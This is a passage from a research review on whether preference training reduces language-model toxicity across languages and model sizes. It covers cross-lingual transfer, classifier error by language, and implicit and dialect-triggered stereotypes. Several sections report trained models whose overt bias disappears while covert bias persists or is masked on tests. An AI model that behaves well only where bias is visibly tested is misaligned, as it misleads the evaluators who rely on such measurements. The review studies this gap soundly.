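Preference training in English clearly reduced toxicity in other languages. The figures are averages over all 17 languages, and a drop in English alone could not have lowered them this much.

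The reduction is smaller for the larger BLOOM model, but the researchers trained the two differently. They updated every parameter of the models with 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. For the models with 7 or 8 billion, they used QLoRA, which trains only small added components amounting to less than 2% of the parameters. When they trained BLOOM 1.7B with QLoRA, it stayed more toxic than the version with every parameter updated. The training method therefore probably explains at least part of the gap between the BLOOM models.

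In mGPT, a higher learning rate reduced toxicity more but made the continuations less predictable to a separate language model, which suggests they were less fluent. Some loss of predictability is expected, because the most natural continuation of an abusive opening is often abusive.

#### Why the training transfers

Li, Yong and Bach examined mGPT's neurons for an explanation. Using a toxicity detector trained on English comments, they found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic prompts and made toxic words more likely. Many of these neurons promoted related words in several languages. One raised the probability of sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages.

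The researchers then suppressed all 36 of these neurons, which lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Increasing the activity of four of them made the model continue harmless openings, such as "I want to", with obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After English-only DPO, the 36 neurons were less active on toxic prompts in every language, so DPO had apparently suppressed a mechanism that the languages share.

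If transfer depends on representations shared across languages, the training should transfer best to languages that the model represents much as it represents English. To check this, the researchers took 200 prompts in each language and measured how often a prompt could be matched to its English counterpart using the model's internal representations. The correlation between this accuracy and the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 in BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 in Llama 2 7B. Transfer was strongest in languages closely related to English, such as Dutch, Spanish and German. It was weakest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

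This suggests that English training might carry over better in a larger model, because the model might represent different languages more similarly. The researchers didn't test this, and they traced the neurons only in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### English-only and multilingual data at two sizes

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compared different mixtures of languages at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They started from Llama models that no longer reliably refused harmful requests and retrained them with DPO, using pairs of answers in which the preferred one was always a refusal. The test had 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. Two guard models judged the answers, and a third model decided when they disagreed.

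The low-resource languages here are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The table gives the average share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Preference data | Languages tested | 8 billion, before → after | 70 billion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | high-resource | 59.8% → 1.8% | 67.2% → 1.2% |
| English only | low-resource | 59.0% → 3.3% | 68.7% → 9.1% |
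| All 12 languages | high-resource | 59.8% → 1.1% | 67.2% → 0.2% |
| All 12 languages | low-resource | 59.0% → 6.0% | 68.7% → 0.8% |

With data in all 12 languages, the larger model improved more than the smaller one on every scale. In low-resource languages, its harmful answers fell by 68 points, compared with 53 for the smaller model, and its log-odds shift was 5.6, compared with 3.1.

With English data alone, the larger model's absolute drop in low-resource languages was still slightly larger (60 points versus 56), because it started higher. But its log-odds shift was smaller (3.1 versus 3.7), and it was less safe after training in all six languages. The difference was greatest in Slovenian, where the larger model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests and the smaller model to 2.1%.

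The English set had 2,889 pairs, a twelfth as many as the full set, so the amount of data could also matter. However, training on a third mixture, with 17,334 pairs in the six high-resource languages, again left the larger model less safe than the smaller one in low-resource languages (5.2% against 3.9%). This result points towards language coverage, rather than the amount of data, as the explanation.

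Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data alone is insufficient. Their results support this for the 70-billion-parameter model but not for the smaller one, which gave fewer harmful answers on average after English-only training (2.5%) than after training in all 12 languages (3.5%).

This is only indirect evidence about toxicity, because the test counts many kinds of harmful help and the starting models were not base models. The starting models also came from outside the study, so the changes that had weakened their refusals may not have been equivalent at both sizes. Meta's own Instruct models showed the opposite pattern to the English-only runs. In low-resource languages, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 18.5% of requests and the 70-billion-parameter model to 4.4%.

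### What translation changes

Translating a prompt can add abuse, remove abuse or make the wording unnatural. *Aya Model* (2024) translated English prompts that RealToxicityPrompts had classed as non-toxic. Perspective API labelled 0.3% of the English originals toxic, but the German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese versions contained about 5% more toxic prompts than those in the ten other languages. Removing the newly toxic prompts leaves each set harmless according to the classifier, but the languages no longer have exactly the same prompts.

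Most prompts in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* are not translated. However, the researchers found very little toxic text in nine of the languages, including Italian, French and Czech, so they added about 70,000 machine-translated prompts (16.8% of the collection). If all the translations are in those nine languages, they make up almost a third of the prompts there, and probably a larger share of the toxic ones. The toxicity scores of original and translated texts had a correlation of 0.725, so translation often changed the score noticeably.

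Part of the difference between Italian and the four-language group could therefore come from the prompts. Translation is less likely to explain why Llama 2-Chat's toxicity reduction in Italian was larger at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, because both sizes received the same prompts.

### Classifier quality by language

Even with perfect translations, the classifier may treat languages differently. *Toxic Bias* (2023) argues that Perspective API wrongly scores German text as more toxic, and notes that few studies have systematically checked the tool's accuracy across languages. Perspective API uses separate single-language models for German and Portuguese, two of the four languages in which the Aya team found unusually many toxic prompts. The classifier may therefore account for part of the excess.

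If a toxicity classifier's error rates differ between languages, equal reductions in toxicity can look unequal. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones in English, but catches 60% and wrongly flags 14% in another language. If training lowers actual toxicity by 20 points in both, the measured drop is 15.2 points in English and 9.2 in the other language. Comparing model sizes within one language is safer, as long as the error rates don't change with size. Averaging over languages before comparing sizes can hide a trend that appears only in languages where the classifier works poorly.

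The language a model answers in can also affect its score. If it answers a Latvian prompt in English, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore measured how often models answered in the language of the request.

These toxicity results largely omit the languages most likely to have weak safety training. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* and Li, Yong and Bach both used only the 17 languages that Perspective API supports, which leaves out most languages with little online text. Their prompts also rarely mix languages, but *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists switching between languages and mixing scripts as ways to draw toxic output from a safety-trained model.

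## Implicit toxicity that remains after preference training

People can demean others without using insults or slurs, and preference training seems to reduce this implicit toxicity less than it reduces open abuse. The clearest evidence comes from tests of stereotypes, where trained models describe a group more favourably than before when the prompt names it. But when only dialect indicates the group, their associations stay about as negative as they were before training. In some model families, these associations are also stronger in larger models. Preference training can't be the cause of that pattern, because it also appears in models without such training.

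Most of these tests measure which words a model links with a group, not what it writes to users. A model that links a dialect with laziness might never call anyone lazy, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxic output.

### Hostility without overt markers

| Form | Mild example | What the reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Insinuation | "I'm sure she earned the promotion. She and the manager are very close." | She didn't earn it. |
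| Stereotype | "He's remarkably punctual for someone from there." | People from there are usually late. |
| Sarcasm | "Wonderful, another pensioner at the wheel. We'll be home by Christmas." | Old people drive too slowly. |
| Euphemism | "They're not really our kind of people." | The speaker looks down on them. |

Every word in these examples is harmless on its own. A rater has to infer the unstated claim and be fairly sure the writer meant it before objecting. Careful raters can disagree about that, whereas a slur leaves much less room for doubt.

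Preference data probably makes the problem worse. Raters compare whole answers, so they may notice a condescending remark and still prefer the answer that contains it because that answer is more useful. The reward model learns from these choices, so it can only penalize what raters reject fairly consistently. Meta's safety reward model did little better than chance when annotators saw almost no difference between two answers, and a pair that differs only by a condescending remark is probably close to that case.

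Automated judges miss implicit toxicity too. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 label answers as explicitly toxic, implicitly toxic or non-toxic. In a preliminary test, it recognized 68.8% of its own implicitly toxic answers. The researchers also reviewed the labels by hand and found that nearly 30% of the answers labelled non-toxic were implicitly toxic. Preference data labelled by a language model could contain similar mistakes, though newer judges may make fewer.

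Reward models can also be biased against a dialect, the subject of *Rejected Dialects* (2025). *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language and often preferred texts not written in it. Training with such a reward model could discourage the dialect without reducing stereotypes about its speakers.

### How much toxicity classifiers miss

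Wen and colleagues also tested five classifiers on GPT-3.5 answers that were hostile without being openly abusive. Three people labelled each answer. The miss rate is the share of toxic answers that a classifier labelled non-toxic. The table compares miss rates on these answers with those on two older datasets.

| Classifier | Tweets with offensive keywords | ToxiGen | Implicitly toxic GPT-3.5 answers |
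|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 14.1% | 72.3% | 96.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.2% | 67.9% | 96.7% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen | 14.4% | 34.0% | 75.1% |
| Classifier trained on chatbot conversations | 1.9% | 20.9% | 64.1% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as judge | 6.2% | 9.2% | 58.5% |

One answer defended child labour in the Industrial Revolution by saying it taught children useful skills. Perspective API gave it a score of 0.03.

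The GPT-3.5 answers were deliberately subtle, so these tools would miss less of the toxicity in ordinary output than the last column shows. But Perspective API also missed most of the ToxiGen statements, which were not written to be as subtle. If implicit toxicity like GPT-3.5's rose from 5% to 10% of a model's output, the rate measured by a classifier that missed 96.7% of it would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. The Perspective scores for GPT-3, InstructGPT and the other series therefore measure mainly overt toxicity.

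Crude language may decline faster with model size than hostility towards groups, though the evidence is slight. In the results from Luong and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat's Perspective score for profanity was 32% lower at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion, while its score for identity attacks was only 20% lower. The comparison has no base models, and Perspective is poor at detecting implicit hostility.

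### Stereotypes triggered by dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models for prejudice that appears without any mention of race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changes "I be" to "I am". They also used 2,000 tweets in each dialect that did not match in meaning. The matched and unmatched tweets gave similar results overall.

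The researchers placed each tweet in prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the model's probabilities for 37 adjectives. For the matched tweets, an adjective's association with African American English is the average of

log [ p(adjective | African American English) / p(adjective | Standard American English) ]

over all pairs. A positive value means that the model considers the adjective more likely after the African American English version. To measure overt attitudes, the researchers replaced the tweets with the words "black" and "white".

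GPT-3.5's five strongest overt associations with Black people were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". Its five strongest covert associations, those triggered by dialect, were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". GPT-4's covert list was similar, and its overt list was also entirely positive. For every model in the study, the covert associations were more negative than any found in surveys of Americans going back to 1933.

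Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors. They concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not explain the results. Single features of African American English, such as "ain't" or "finna", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

#### Before and after human feedback

The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compares GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 on stereotype strength and favourability. Stereotype strength is the average association for adjectives that Americans applied to Black people in 1933 minus the average for the other adjectives. Favourability is the average rating of the model's five strongest associations, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

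| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | below 0.05 |
| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 | below 0.001 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 | 0.6 |

A covert strength of 0.187 means that the dialect raised the probability of the stereotypical adjectives about 21% more than that of the others.

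Overt attitudes clearly improved, while covert ones showed no significant change. A real change in covert attitudes is still possible, but a large improvement is unlikely. If the nine prompts count as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change in covert strength runs from about −0.03 to 0.10, compared with an overt drop of 0.25. According to the paper's abstract, human feedback worsens the discrepancy between covert and overt attitudes. In these figures, the gap widened mainly because overt attitudes improved.

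Hofmann and colleagues treat the comparison as isolating the effect of human feedback. But InstructGPT's training also includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the improvement in overt attitudes may not come from preference training alone.

#### By model size

The preprint also gives stereotype strength for three families of models without preference training.

| Model | Parameters | Covert | Overt |
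|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 120 million | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 350 million | 0.090 | −0.040 |
| GPT-2 | 770 million | 0.105 | −0.006 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.089 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | base version | 0.118 | −0.058 |
| RoBERTa | large version | 0.166 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 60 million | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| T5 | 220 million | 0.074 | −0.002 |
| T5 | 770 million | 0.073 | −0.011 |
| T5 | 2.8 billion | 0.113 | −0.091 |

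Hofmann and colleagues conclude that larger models show more covert and less overt prejudice. This holds for T5 and RoBERTa, but GPT-2 showed almost the same level of each at 120 million and 1.6 billion parameters.

In the paper's comparison by size, GPT-3.5 is the only model in the largest group, so the effect of size there is mixed with the effect of human feedback. GPT-3 helps separate the two because it has about the same number of parameters but was trained without human feedback. Its covert strength, 0.153, is well above that of any GPT-2 model, which is consistent with covert strength increasing with size. But its overt strength, 0.135, is higher than every model's in the table. The low overt prejudice in the largest group therefore probably comes from GPT-3.5's later training, not its size.

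The increase in covert stereotyping may also depend on how well a model recognizes the dialect, since it has to recognize a dialect before it can apply a stereotype to its speakers. The smallest T5 model was much worse than the others at predicting text in African American English, and its covert associations included "faithful" and "loyal" as well as "ignorant". The increase from the smallest T5 model to the next could therefore reflect better recognition rather than more prejudice.

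#### Follow-up studies

Other researchers have since extended the method. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) replaces the adjective probabilities with ratings of each tweet's author and finds more bias when a model receives both versions of a tweet together. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) adds two Nigerian varieties of English. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, so they partly reflect how that model imitates Nigerian writing, although two native speakers checked them.

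*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label matched messages in the two American dialects for toxicity and anger. If a judge rates the same message as more toxic in one dialect, that is unfair, and a model could also improve its toxicity score just by using that dialect less.

### Implicit associations from 1 to 405 billion parameters

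*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of sizes, using base versions of Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2. In the implicit test, a model filled two blanks in a sentence such as "___ is good as ___ is bad", choosing from a shuffled list of five words for each of two groups. An answer counted as stereotyped only if both choices matched the traditional stereotype. In the explicit test, the model rated its agreement with a full statement of the stereotype. The topics were age, disability, race and three kinds of gender stereotype.

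Explicit bias fell with model size, to 3% at 405 billion parameters, while implicit bias rose to about 72%. If the 3% figure is right, the largest model has almost no explicit bias left for preference training to remove, so the absolute reduction would have to be smaller at that size.

Part of the implicit increase could come from larger models being better at the task. A model that chose two words at random would give a stereotyped answer 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). An unbiased model that understood it should take one word from each group would give a stereotyped answer 50% of the time. That difference could add 22 points without any increase in bias, but it can't explain a score of 72%. The Llama generations were also trained on different amounts of text, so size is not the only difference between the models.

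The researchers then trained the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, testing each model every 100 steps. In both models, explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range. This is the most direct evidence here about preference training at more than one size, but the two sizes are close together and both small.

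Averaged over the six topics, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, the largest model, had 21% explicit bias and 68% implicit bias. If the base-model figures are averages over the same topics, Meta's training raised explicit bias from 3% to 21% and hardly changed implicit bias. One possible explanation for the increase is that the base model often failed to give a clear rating, which would make its explicit bias look lower than it was.

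*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) reports a similar pattern across generations of OpenAI models. On a measure of how differently a model treats two groups, average explicit bias fell from 0.81 in GPT-3 to 0.08 in GPT-4o, while implicit bias increased over the generations. These models differ in much more than size, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Persistence and displacement

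Two processes could leave a trained model with mostly implicit toxicity. Training could remove overt toxicity without reducing the implicit kind (persistence), or it could make implicit toxicity more common (displacement), for example because the reward model scores a sly insult higher than a neutral answer.

The two are easy to confuse because implicit toxicity can also rise slightly under persistence. Suppose a hypothetical base model's outputs are 80% clean, 10% overtly toxic and 10% implicitly toxic. Training cuts the odds of overt toxicity relative to clean text by a factor of ten, but the reward model doesn't distinguish implicit toxicity from clean text. Implicit toxicity then rises to about 11% of outputs.

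| | Clean | Overt | Implicit | Implicit per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.5 |
| After training, persistence | 87.9% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 12.5 |
| After training, displacement | 79.0% | 1.0% | 20.0% | 25.3 |

Under persistence, the implicitly toxic share of all output rises from 10% to 11% because reducing overt toxicity shifts probability to the remaining outputs. Implicit toxicity also rises from half to 91% of toxic output, which could be mistaken for a shift toward subtler toxicity. The last column distinguishes persistence from displacement, because the ratio of implicitly toxic to clean output changes only under displacement.

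Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and Zhao and colleagues' DPO results best fit the view that implicit toxicity persists through preference training. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) argues instead that alignment redirects stereotyping. It tests for stereotypes about the same groups in seven types of task, which makes it easier to see whether a stereotype that disappears from one task appears in another.

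#### A test that seems to show displacement

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which compared Llama 3 70B with its Instruct version. In the implicit test, the models were asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", and a score of 50% means no bias in either direction. In the explicit test, they were asked how far they agreed with a given pairing.

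| Test | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |
| Implicit, typical Black and white names | — | 38.5% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" marked as colours | — | 93.6% |

The odds of a stereotyped pairing rose from 1.8 to 10.6, far higher than if the existing bias had simply persisted. But the Instruct model seems to have read the two words as colours. Its share of stereotyped pairings hardly changed when the prompt said that the words were colours, and fell below 50% when names made it clear that the question was about people.

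The researchers found further signs of this inside the 8-billion-parameter version. They copied the model's internal activity for "black" and "white" into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. Activity from the Instruct model pushed the answer towards colour, while activity from the base model did not strongly favour either answer. When they made the Instruct model process the words as it would after "Race:", stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

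Sun and colleagues suggest that training teaches a model to avoid bias only when it recognizes that race is involved. Many of the pairings may instead reflect the general use of "black" for bad things, as in "black mark", rather than judgements about people. The remaining 71.2% suggests that recognizing race isn't enough to remove the bias, at least with this method.

The first explanation would fit the dialect results, because a dialect can evoke a stereotype without making race the topic. It also fits the race scores from Zhao and colleagues, whose test used names. All six of their trained models gave stereotyped answers on race less than half the time, although their scores on gender and occupation ranged from 73% to 100%. Sun and colleagues' paper shares an author with the dialect study, so they are not fully independent.

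The behavioural comparison of base and Instruct models covers only one size. The 8-billion-parameter Instruct model's 97.3% is slightly higher than the larger model's 91.4%, so these results don't show displacement growing with size, but both figures are close to the maximum.

### Are larger models subtler?

Tests of newer trained models still find a lot of toxicity but provide little evidence about the effect of size. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B Instruct produced toxic output 33.7% of the time when given ToxiGen prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did so 39.5% of the time. However, the models come from different releases, and the comparison doesn't include their base versions. The rates may also include explicitly toxic outputs, even though the toxicity in the prompts is mostly implicit.

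*MDIT-Bench* (2025) tests subtle toxicity in models that process images as well as text. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 67.2% on the ordinary test to 33.7% in a harder setting with 128 examples in the prompt. A model can therefore do fairly well on an ordinary test and still have much more toxicity that appears in certain contexts. The paper found no strict relation between this hidden toxicity and performance on the ordinary test.

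The evidence so far supports the view that overt toxicity disappears and leaves the implicit part more visible. The evidence that larger models are more subtly toxic comes mainly from association tests on models without preference training, and better understanding of the task or dialect could explain part of that trend. Both views could be true, since a larger base model might start with more implicit toxicity that preference training then does not remove.

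Better data could separate these possibilities. Researchers would need base and trained versions of the same models at several sizes, and people to sort their ordinary written output into clean text, overt toxicity, implicit toxicity and refusals. The explanations predict different changes in the amount of implicit toxicity per 100 clean outputs:

| Explanation | Base models, as size increases | Change after preference training |
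|---|---|---|
| Overt toxicity disappears and exposes the rest | no change | none at any size |
| Larger models are subtler from the start | rises | none at any size |
| Training displaces toxicity into subtler forms | either | rises at every size |
| Training displaces more of it in larger models | either | rises more at larger sizes |

The labellers should include members of the groups concerned, who may recognize insinuations that others miss.

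The samples would also have to be large. Suppose that training raises implicit toxicity from 5% to 7% in a large model and leaves it at 5% in a small one. Researchers would need about 4,100 labelled outputs from each of the four models (both sizes, before and after training) to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.
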